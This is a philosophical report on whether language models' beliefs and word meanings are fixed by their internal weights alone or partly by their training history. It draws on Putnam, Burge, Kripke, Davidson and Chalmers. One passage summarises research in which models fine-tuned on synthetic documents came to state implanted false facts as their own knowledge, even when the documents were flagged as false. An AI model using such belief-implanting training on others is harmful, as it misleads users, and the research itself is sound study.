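# Do language models' beliefs and word meanings depend on how their training text uses words?

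## What the question asks: causing a belief and settling what the belief is

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. The model gets almost all its words from this training corpus. Philosophers and AI researchers agree that the corpus shapes what goes on inside the model, much as schooling shapes a person's opinions, but they disagree about whether it also helps settle what the model's words mean and what the model believes. If it does, two models could be identical inside and still believe different things because they learned from different text. Looking inside a model might then not be enough to tell what it believes, and therefore whether it is honest.

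### How a model comes to have its internal states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model itself is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, describe the task that gives these models their name. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

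P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "The capital of France is", a network with random weights spreads probability over thousands of possible next tokens. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the corpus and computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave that token. If the token is "Paris", a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty and moves on to the next example. Anything the weights come to hold about France is there because it helped predict text, not because someone entered it.

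Few developers publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI released everything that went into its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage, pretraining, used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, about 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. Two shorter stages followed, the first with 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the second with long documents.

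At this point the model can continue a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. Developers improve these abilities in post-training, where they train the model further on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Some of the post-training text comes from other models rather than people. In this report, "training corpus" includes all of this text.

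The weights stay the same after training ends, while the activations are numbers that the network computes anew, layer by layer, each time it processes a text. Human psychology has a similar division. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief may be at the front of her mind while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and for the rest of the day she holds it without thinking about it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this division to neural networks, where lasting beliefs would be in the weights and momentary judgements in the activations. The weights and the input text together determine the activations, so two models with identical weights that process the same sentence go through the same internal states.

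### Content, reference and belief

Anyone who thinks must think something, and philosophers call what they think the content of the thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains. Someone who believes that it is raining and someone who hopes that it is raining have different attitudes with the same content. Belief is the attitude of taking the content to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, an example from the encyclopedia's entry on belief.

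Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. "Paris" usually refers to the capital of France, but for people in one part of Texas it often refers to a nearby town. "Paris is crowded this weekend" can therefore be true when one speaker says it and false when another does, and the same is true of the beliefs they express. So the content of a sentence or belief depends at least partly on reference.

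Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare language model has no beliefs. He pointed out that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Millière and Buckner warn against reading too much into the training task. The goal that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does, and they call the mistake of assuming it does the redescription fallacy. They are right, but this removes only one argument against model beliefs and provides none in favour. Chalmers avoids the problem by proposing a looser family of "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees. Such attitudes are enough for the distinction between causing a belief and settling what the belief is, which requires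 only a state that is about something and can be right or wrong.

### Two kinds of dependence

Let H be a model's training history: the text, where it came from, what its writers were talking about, and the training procedure. Let S be the model's internal state, meaning its weights and activations. Let C be the content of that state, meaning what the model believes or what its words mean.

Causal dependence is the claim that H produces S. Constitutive dependence is the claim that S and H together fix C:

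C = f(S, H)

where, at least sometimes, a different H with the very same S gives a different C. The word "constitutive" is standard in this debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* (2013) uses it to define externalism, the view that content depends partly on what lies outside the thinker. Internalists deny this. For them C = g(S), and H has no place in the formula.

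The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) has a pair of examples that make the difference plain. A mosquito bite is a mark that a mosquito made. A surgeon with fine enough instruments could produce a mark exactly like it, down to the last cell, and it would still not be a mosquito bite. Cancer is different. Radiation may have caused it, but whether a patient has cancer is a fact about the patient's body, and the cause could have been something else entirely. The question for language models is whether a belief is more like the bite or more like the cancer. (The bite, note, is still on the skin. An externalist can happily agree that a model's beliefs are inside the model.)

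It is uncontroversial that a language model's beliefs causally depend on its training text, because training consists entirely of adjusting the model's weights in response to that text. Experiments confirm this for particular beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had a language model write 10,000 documents for each of 25 false facts, all taking the fact for granted. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on each set of documents. The trained models used the false fact in estimates and in debugging code, and presented it as their own knowledge. When the original model was only given the fact in its prompt, which could affect its activations but not its weights, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from if it went along with it. Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not* (2025), found that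 training could implant a false fact even when every document carried a notice that the fact was false.

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim. But such results are hard to use in the dispute over constitutive dependence, mainly because S changed along with H in every case. An internalist expects exactly these results, because if H produces S, and S alone fixes C, then a change in the training text will change what the model believes.

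To separate the two views, one would have to compare two models with the same S but different H. The models would have the same weights, so they would give the same answers to the same prompts, apart from randomness in how a program picks each token. No test of their behaviour could tell them apart, and both sides can accept every measurement anyone makes of the models. The arguments therefore have to come from theories of meaning and from judgements about cases, above all the thought experiments that Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published in the 1970s, in which two people are alike on the inside but live in different surroundings or among speakers who use a word differently.

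Those cases convinced many philosophers, but not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 poll in which 51% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20% internalism, with the rest giving some other answer. Researchers disagree in a similar way about language models. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), hold that a word refers because of its natural history, whatever the user of the word believes or has experienced. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), arguing that examining the internal computation is the wrong way to find out what "Paris" is about. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), take nearly the opposite position. They argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that nobody can determine it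 from the training data.

Some views fall between internalism and externalism. Chalmers thinks that mental states have both wide content, which depends partly on the environment, and narrow content, which depends on the internal state alone. The narrow content of a belief about water might be something like "the clear liquid around here", which would be the same for two thinkers whose surroundings contained different liquids. Narrow content appeals to anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, since identical internal states produce identical behaviour. An externalist can also accept that some words depend on outside factors more than others. It is fairly easy to imagine that what someone means by "arthritis" depends on other people, and much harder to imagine this for "something" or "exists".

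### Textual use and practice

The phrase "how the corpus uses words" hides an ambiguity, and the two readings lead to different answers.

In a large corpus, the word "paracetamol" turns up near "headache", "tablet", "dose" and "liver", seldom near "violin", and more often after "take" than after "bake". This pattern of which words occur with which others is textual use. But people do much more with the word than write it. Pharmacists hand over a box when a customer asks for paracetamol, factories test batches to make sure the tablets contain it, and a parent who is unsure whether a syrup counts as paracetamol will ask a pharmacist and accept the answer. These activities are practice, and hardly any of it is written down. Shanahan, following Wittgenstein, stresses how much of human language is practice. A child learns to talk among people who share its world, while a language model learns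 the statistics of the text those people write.

A word's use in training text can easily change while its use among people stays the same, because engineers edit the text. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion, all in English, after filtering and removing duplicates. The team then raised the share of science and software and repeated the documents that scored highest for quality. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Choices like these may well change how often "paracetamol" occurs near "hepatotoxicity", but they don't change what a pharmacist hands over when someone asks for paracetamol.

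Practice can affect the weights only through the text it produces or through the people who judge a model's answers during post-training. So two communities could in principle apply a word to different things and yet produce exactly the same text. If developers ran the same training procedure on each community's text, with the same random numbers, they would get the same weights. H would differ and S would not. This is the clean case for constitutive dependence, and only practice varies in it.

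In principle, S could stay the same while the training text varied, because there are vastly more possible corpora than possible models. A model with 7 billion weights at 32 bits each has 224 billion bits of state, so it has at most 2 to the power of 224 billion possible states. A corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens could differ in 2 to the power of 5.9 trillion ways, even if each token were a choice between only two. Any fixed training procedure must therefore produce exactly the same weights from a great many different corpora. Nobody will ever come across such a pair. If somebody did, it is hard to see why the difference in wording alone should matter to what the models believe, unless the two texts linked the models to different people or things, which is again a question about practice.

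### Why this matters for honesty

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. If one of Sutradhar and Roger's models really believes the false fact from its training and repeats it to a user, the model is honest without being truthful, because it is sincerely stating a false belief. A speaker who means to lie can also say something true by mistake.

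Catching a lie, then, seems to require comparing the content of the statement with the content of the belief. Researchers can read the statement, but to find the belief they increasingly turn to the activations, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained to pick out some property such as truth. Complete enough knowledge of S would in principle reveal everything the model believes if internalism is correct, but not if constitutive dependence holds. In the same way, a dermatologist with a perfect image of a burn could not tell from the image alone that the sun had caused it. Chalmers accepts that on an externalist view the interpreter also needs facts about the system's environment. Developers have some of these facts because they hold the corpus, but they lack the facts about the linguistic practice that produced it. It is less clear whether detecting a lie requires knowing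 both contents in full or only knowing that they differ.

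## Human cases where meaning depends on other people, and the same cases for models

Philosophers first made the arguments for constitutive dependence about people. Most of these arguments describe a speaker who stays the same internally while something outside her changes, and ask whether her words still mean what they did. Philosophers have varied the liquid in the lakes, how doctors use a word, the true author of a theorem and the speaker's entire past. Many who accept one of these cases reject another, so each needs to be assessed separately before anyone applies it to a language model.

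### Water on two planets

In 1975, Hilary Putnam challenged a pair of assumptions that he found in most earlier philosophy. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that if two people are in exactly the same psychological state, their words are true of the same things.

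Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which resembles Earth so closely that people there speak English. The one important difference is the liquid in its lakes and oceans. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell XYZ from H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth who thinks the same thoughts. Yet "water" refers to H₂O when Oscar says it and to XYZ when his double does, so Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

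Putnam argues that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, when nobody had heard of H₂O. On his account, people who point at a glass and say "this is water" mean the word to apply to anything that is the same liquid as most of what speakers around them call water. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take decades of research, and people can get it wrong. An English sailor who reached Twin Earth in 1750 and called the liquid in its sea "water" would have been mistaken, though chemists would have taken about fifty years to discover the error.

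One objection is that human bodies contain a lot of water, so Oscar and his double could not really be identical inside. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, points to an easy fix, which is to tell the story about a metal such as aluminium, with a lookalike metal on the other planet.

A more serious reply is that "water" applies to both liquids when either man uses it, so its meaning doesn't differ between them. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, offers an example in its favour. Someone learns the word "crack" from cracks less than half a centimetre deep, but could have learned it from slightly deeper ones. It is hardly plausible that she would have a concept of shallow cracks in the first case and a concept of deep cracks in the second. The samples from which people learn a word always share many accidental features, such as their age or temperature,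 and most of these plainly aren't part of the meaning. Farkas thinks a feature matters only if it affects the person's experience or interests. But in that case the difference is inside the person, and the internalist can explain it.

Putnam has a partial answer. People who use "water" care about what the stuff is, as well as how it looks. Both Oscars share this interest, and what satisfies it is outside them. Nobody who learns "crack" has a similar interest in depth, so the two examples are not really alike. However, this answer limits the argument to words that people use with an interest in some hidden nature, and it is unclear how many such words there are.

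Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, describes how this extends from words to beliefs. If people can usually express their thoughts in words, and what the words mean depends on the outside world, then what people believe depends on it too. Dierig argues for the same step in more detail. Oscar's double sincerely agrees with the sentence "There is water within one kilometre", and he is right, because there is XYZ nearby. In the English of Earth, the same sentence would be false on Twin Earth, because there is no H₂O there. A good translation doesn't turn a true sentence into a false one, so the double's sentence cannot mean what the English one does, and his agreeing with it is no reason to credit him with a belief about water.

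### Words that depend on experts

Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, a common tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Even so, his word "elm" applied only to elms and his word "beech" only to beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. The two words differed in meaning because other people could tell the trees apart, and he would have accepted their judgement.

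Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, fewer sell them, and fewer still know how to test whether a ring is gold. Hardly any of the people who need the word "gold" need to know how to do the test. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. He allowed that some words, such as "chair", need no experts at all.

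An internalist can reply that Putnam did think of the trees differently, one as the tree that experts call "elm" and the other as the tree that experts call "beech". That may well be true, but suppose that people on Twin Earth have swapped the two words. Putnam's double also has the thought "the tree that experts call 'elm'", but the experts around him use the word for beeches, so the same thought refers to a different kind of tree. The internalist can then say that the shared thought is the real content, which is close to what Chalmers means by narrow content, and let reference depend on the speaker's surroundings. This position is respectable, but it gives up the claim that everything about a word's meaning is inside the speaker.

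In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge described a three-step case that concerns belief from the start. A man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis. He correctly believes that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

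In the second step Burge imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his experiences and the words he hears and speaks are all the same up to the moment he voices his fear, but doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatic complaints, including the one in his thigh. In the third step Burge argues that this man cannot believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because he has no word for arthritis and no way to have picked up the idea of it. He believes something else, which may be true. The diseases are the same in both communities and only other people's use of the word differs, so this is the human case closest to the question about training text.

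Internalists usually reply that the man never had the doctors' concept. They say he used "arthritis" to mean some ailment that can affect thighs as well as joints, so his belief about that ailment was true and his only mistake was about what the English word means. This reply has plenty of support. Dierig, who is himself an externalist, reports that most philosophers in the debate think Burge's 1979 cases rest on dubious intuitions. McKinsey accepts that the man seems to believe he has arthritis in his thigh, but questions whether the story shows that the contents of his beliefs depend on his community.

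Burge's best evidence is how the man reacts to the doctor's correction. If he had a private meaning for "arthritis", he could have told the doctor that they were using the word differently. Instead he drops his opinion and wants to know what is wrong with his leg, so he seems to have meant the same disease as the doctor all along. Some patients would say that they were using the word differently, and for them the internalist reading looks better.

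Davidson noticed that Burge's arthritis case applied to him. He had believed that arthritis was an inflammation caused by calcium deposits, so when a doctor told him he had gout, he did not think he had arthritis, although gout is a form of it. He worried that on Burge's view, anyone who misunderstands a word is also confused about their own beliefs. The same difficulty arises when we ask whether a model's honesty can be read from its internal states.

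### Names that survive mistakes

The description theory, an older theory of names, held that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. The speaker's beliefs set the condition, although facts about the world determine who meets it.

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Kripke argued against the description theory, which says that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had actually done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If the description theory is right, people in this scenario who say "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt, since he fits the description. Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and have a false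 belief about him.

A milder, real example is Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote that everyone ignored. Even if this is true, it doesn't mean that people who say "Peano" are talking about Dedekind.

Defenders of the description theory can change the description, so that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replied that most people might come to credit Dedekind with the axioms without a speaker noticing, and the speaker's false belief would still be about Peano. More importantly, he argued, the proposal is circular. If everyone used "Gödel" for the man to whom everyone attributes the proof, nobody would have attributed it to anyone yet.

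In Kripke's own picture, speakers pass a name along a chain. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, who talk to others. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market place, and knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, can still refer to Richard Feynman because the chain leads back to him. One could try to write the chain into a description, such as "whoever stands at the start of the chain that brought me this name". In a footnote, Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the point that any successful theory of reference could be recast as a description in this way. Kripke doubted that his picture was complete enough for that. Even if it were, the description would differ completely from the ones earlier philosophers had in mind, and the person it picked out would depend on a history the speaker cannot inspect.

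A name's reference can also change as speakers pass it along a chain. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar", or an earlier form of the name, once referred to part of the African mainland. Europeans mistakenly applied it to the great island, and it now refers to that island, though nobody meant to change its reference. The details are unclear. People usually attribute the mistake to Marco Polo, who died in 1324, but *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. Evans also imagined that someone accidentally swaps two babies just after their mothers name them. The man everyone knows as Jack is then Jack, even though the woman who raised him gave that name to the other baby.

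Evans agreed that reference needs a causal link, but he placed the link between an object and the information that speakers associate with a name. He argued that the name refers to the object that is the dominant source of that information. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a teaching guide to his paper, describes his best example. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the oldest residents, who mistake him for the young man, call him Turnip. Younger people pick up the name and keep using it after the old people die. If the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, the name now refers to the hermit. If they passed on a great deal, it still refers to the man who left, and the young people would admit this if someone told them the story.

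According to Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change*, Kripke responded that a community's habit of using a name for the thing in front of it can override the older intention to keep the reference. Michael Dummett had already objected that such allowances leave little of the causal theory, since on any theory a name keeps its reference wherever people successfully intend to preserve it. Noonan sides with the critics and sees no obvious solution, while Michaelson (2022) defends a causal theory designed to handle the case. All of them can agree that a speaker may sincerely want to keep using a name as before and still fail.

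Under Evans's theory, unlike the simple chain, the amount of information about each candidate matters, because reference depends on the dominant source of information. Developers could then change what a name refers to in a model's output by repeating some documents and dropping others, for instance when two people share the name and the training text mixes up information about them.

### A speaker with no past

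Davidson's own thought experiment removes the history altogether. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that it has no thoughts at all, and that it recognises nobody because it has never met anyone. He also held that it means nothing by the sound "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that could give the sound a meaning.

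The Swampman verdict is much harder to accept than the others. Oscar's double and Burge's patient believe something different from their counterparts, but Swampman, who can find his way home, supposedly has no belief about where home is. John Searle held that beliefs are inner states that require nothing outside the believer, so on his view Swampman believes everything Davidson did. An externalist could also reject the Swampman verdict and keep the others, by holding that a thinker's history, if it has one, affects the content of its thoughts, but that thoughts can have content without a history. Davidson softened the claim in a footnote, where he did not deny that something made by accident or by design could think. On his view, Swampman only needs time to build up the right causal history, though Davidson did not say how much.

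Training brought an ordinary language model to its present state one example at a time, and a copy of its weights has the same origin, so neither is a Swampman. Swampman's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. It would answer every prompt just as the trained model does. Anyone who thinks the trained model has beliefs because of its weights alone should think this file has them too.

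### What people blind from birth know about colour

In all these stories the philosopher decides what is inside the speaker's head. Research on blindness describes real people who learn words for things they have never perceived, largely from other people's talk. John Locke thought such learning would be shallow. In his example, which Kim and colleagues (2019) retell, a blind person learns that marigolds are yellow but thinks "yellow" names a texture.

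A later study by Judy Kim's team at Johns Hopkins University tested how deeply blind people understand colour. Twenty people blind from birth and 19 sighted people took part in three experiments, the first of which covered both the colours of real objects and the reasons for them (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Like sighted people, the blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). Someone who had only memorised a list of objects and colours would have no particular reason to know that.

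The 2019 study was about how animals look. Inverse, a science news site, reports that 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out of a group. The two groups did about equally well in most tasks. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. The paper also describes an earlier study of fruit and vegetables, in which most blind participants could name the colours accurately but did not use colour to sort the items into groups.

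People seem to pick up even quite odd associations from language, or at least without sight. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from early in life say so too, but less strongly.

These results count against the idea that a word must be empty for someone who has never perceived what it stands for. They don't favour externalism over internalism, because an internalist can explain them by what years of conversation changed inside the participants' heads. Locke's imaginary blind person is a better test. If she says "marigolds are yellow" and thinks yellow is a texture, Burge's reasoning implies that she has said something true about a colour she badly misunderstands, whereas on the internalist reading she has said something about a texture. It also matters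 that blind people handle bananas, ask questions and hear when they have made a mistake, as well as taking in words.

### One text from two planets

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers applies the Twin Earth case to "pure thinkers", beings that think without any senses. He imagines two physically identical pure thinkers that can receive and produce language, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. The first uses "water" to refer to H₂O and the second uses it to refer to XYZ, because they are in contact with different communities of speakers. He sees no obvious reason why the same could not hold for language models, if they refer to anything at all.

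The case becomes more exact with a training corpus in it. Suppose developers on each planet train a model only on text that people wrote before 1750, and suppose the two collections match letter for letter. No document mentions H₂O or XYZ, because no writer had heard of either. The developers use the same program, the same starting weights and the same random numbers, and they feed in the documents in the same order. The two runs perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so they end with identical weights:

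text(Earth) = text(Twin Earth), therefore weights(Earth) = weights(Twin Earth)

Textual use is also identical, since "water" occurs near "river" and after "drink" as often in one corpus as in the other. Practice differs, because the people who wrote one corpus washed in H₂O and the people who wrote the other washed in XYZ. Both models output "water" when asked what falls from rain clouds. If externalism is right and carries over to models, one answer is about H₂O and the other is about XYZ. In that case, textual use and the weights are not enough to fix the reference, because both are the same for the two models.

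Putnam's case works better for models than for people in two respects. First, human bodies contain water, so Oscar and his double cannot be physically identical, but weights are numbers and two models can have the same ones. Second, models avoid an objection that Miller raises in *'Water' and 'Water'*. Putnam assumes that Oscar and his double know the same word, but words from different planets have different origins and may be different words. If they are, and knowing a word is part of a person's psychology, the two men are not psychologically alike. With models, we can compare the files, which match whether or not the words count as the same. Even for people, if the word a speaker knows depends on where it came from, then the speaker's psychology already depends partly on something outside the speaker. Miller claims only to have found a gap in the most famous argument for externalism, not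 to have refuted externalism.

Farkas's worry is harder to answer. No difference between H₂O and XYZ ever affected the text of either corpus, so why not say that "water" in both models applies to both liquids? For Oscar, the answer was that he cares what the liquid really is. Writers before 1750 also cared what things really were, as their writing about counterfeit gold and adulterated wine shows. A model trained on that text would presumably treat "it looks like gold but it isn't" as a sensible remark. It is much less clear whether the model would care about the difference or only write like people who do.

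If someone secretly swapped the two storage drives, both models would work exactly as before, but an externalist would have to say that the drive now on Earth contains words for XYZ, at least at first. Philosophers discuss a human version, called "slow switching", in which a traveller's words gradually change their reference. The externalist's conclusion is less absurd than it sounds, because the surgeon's perfect copy of a mosquito bite also differs from a real bite only in its origin.

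### A model trained only on laymen's text

Burge's case needs two communities on one planet. Ordinary people in both write the same messages about stiff fingers and aching wrists, and occasionally complain of arthritis in the thigh. Doctors in the first community use "arthritis" only for joint conditions, while doctors in the second apply it more widely. Developers in each community collect only the ordinary people's messages and delete every passage in which a doctor or a dictionary explains the word. The two corpora are identical, so the same training run gives identical weights. Suppose each model then outputs the sentence "Arthritis can occur in the thigh."

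If the community determines what "arthritis" means in a model's output, the first model's statement is false and the second's is true. If the training corpus determines it, the word applies to whatever best fits the laymen's messages, and the two statements mean the same thing.

There is a good case that the community determines what "arthritis" means. On Burge's view, each layman already used the word with the doctors' meaning, even when he was wrong about the disease. Deleting the doctors' explanations does not change what the laymen meant, so the first corpus consists of many true statements about arthritis and a few false ones. If the model inherits the writers' word at all, it inherits it with that meaning, but whether models do inherit reference in this way is a separate question.

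On the other side, Burge's patient lived among doctors and accepted their authority, while the model was trained only on laymen's messages. It is somewhat like a village that has lost touch with its doctors. After several generations, "arthritis" there would probably mean whatever the villagers apply it to, much as "Turnip" came to mean the hermit. The comparison is imperfect, because the villagers develop their own practice, with new patients and new complaints, and a model that has only finished training has not. The community reading therefore looks somewhat stronger, at least until people start to use the model's output as a guide to what the word means. Anyone who already rejects Burge's verdict on the patient will prefer the corpus reading, though laymen's use may be too loose to give a definite answer.

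The missing information in this case exists in writing, unlike the missing information about water before 1750. If the developers added a medical dictionary to the corpus, the weights would change and the model might well output that arthritis affects only joints. Real corpora usually include medical dictionaries and textbooks, so on common medical terms most models are more like a well-read patient than like Burge's patient. The laymen's corpus is closer to real training text for words whose experts write little down, as in some crafts and trades.

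### Where people and models differ

The obvious difference between people and models is perception. Oscar drinks water and can point to it, whereas a model trained only on text has no contact with water except through writers. But several of the human cases depend little on perception. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches by looking at them, and the man in the market place has never met Feynman. For words like these, lacking senses puts a model at no special disadvantage. Chalmers makes a related point about his thinkers without senses. They cannot use "that person" to refer to someone in sight, but they can use it to refer to someone another speaker has just mentioned.

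Intention is a harder problem for models. Kripke's chain requires whoever picks up a name to intend to use it for the same person or thing as the speaker who passed it on. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the chain breaks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against the externalist defence of models. A speaker can refer to something without knowing its nature, but on Kripke's account the speaker must still intend to use the word as others do. It is hard to find such an intention in a training run, which only adjusts weights to reduce a penalty.

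Noonan mentions a weaker condition, that the speaker should not intend to change the reference. Language models satisfy it easily, but so does a tape recorder, so it cannot be enough by itself. Cappelen and Dever quote Kripke's stronger condition in *Making AI Intelligible* but set aside most of the literature on it to see how far his basic picture will go. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that an appeal to history alone makes reference look too thin, as if it were just a line from a token back through the training data to an object. That objection is fair for the tape recorder, but less obviously fair for a model that can use the word in new sentences and draw inferences with it.

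The cases also differ in how long a correction lasts. The patient remembers what his doctor told him. A model may accept the same correction during a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without it unless developers add it to the prompt or retrain the model. Burge's argument, however, does not require that anyone actually correct the speaker. He remarks that the patient could have dropped dead after voicing his fear but before the doctor answered, and would still have had a false belief about arthritis. The argument may require that the speaker be willing to accept correction, and that willingness is part of the internal state, which Burge kept the same in both communities. Developers can test for something like this willingness by telling a model that it has misused a word, although its reply would not settle whether it intends to defer or only writes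 as a deferential person would.

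## How much meaning patterns in text can fix by themselves

The matching texts from Earth and Twin Earth could not determine which liquid "water" stands for, but philosophers design such cases to hide one particular difference. Ordinary text is full of clues to what its words mean. It is less obvious how much a learner could work out from those clues alone, and which words' meanings would remain undetermined.

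### What a word's neighbours reveal

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that one can infer what a word means from the contexts in which it occurs. Linguists usually trace it to Zellig Harris in 1954 and J. R. Firth in 1957. Here is how it works on a text of four sentences:

- The crane lifted a steel beam.
- The crane nested in the marsh.
- The forklift lifted a steel crate.
- The heron nested in the marsh.

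The first "crane" has the neighbours "lifted", "steel" and "beam", ignoring small words such as "the". It shares two of them with "forklift" and none with "heron". The second "crane" shares both its neighbours with "heron" and none with "forklift". A common measure of similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the square root of the product of the two totals:

first "crane" and "forklift": 2 / √(3 × 3) ≈ 0.67

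second "crane" and "heron": 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1

The other two comparisons give 0. So a program with no information about birds or building sites can detect that "crane" has two uses and identify which other word each use resembles. Language models do something similar on a vast scale. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

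However, the program would get the same scores if someone replaced each word with its own number. It would find that word 17 has two uses, one like word 23 and one like word 31, but nothing in the scores would connect either use with birds.

### Meaning as a role in inference

Words with similar neighbours can have different meanings. "Hot" and "cold" both appear near "soup" and "weather", but hot soup isn't cold. Philosophers such as Ned Block and Robert Brandom have developed a more demanding idea, inferential role semantics, which holds that an expression's meaning is its inferential relations to other expressions. For example, one can infer each half of "it is raining and it is cold" from the whole, and the whole from the two halves together. A sign that people use in this way means "and", whatever it looks like.

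Piantadosi and Hill apply the idea to concepts, using Block's example of the equation f = m · a. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it couldn't say much about what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

Can a learner recover inferences from text that never labels them? Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions it can. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The simplest version of the proof imagines speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe. Anyone who believes that Ann has two cats also believes that Ann has a cat, so after saying the first, a speaker is exactly as likely to say the second as to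 repeat herself. "Ann has a dog" is different, because only some of the people who believe in the cats believe in the dog. In general, writing p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

People don't talk like that. The fuller version assumes speakers who try to tell their listener something new in few words. Such speakers avoid saying what already follows, so a sentence should be unusually rare after one that entails it. Both versions assume a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, and counting sentences in a corpus can't replace such a model. By the paper's estimate, the test would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, to work for four-word sentences, and some ten million times as many for ten-word sentences.

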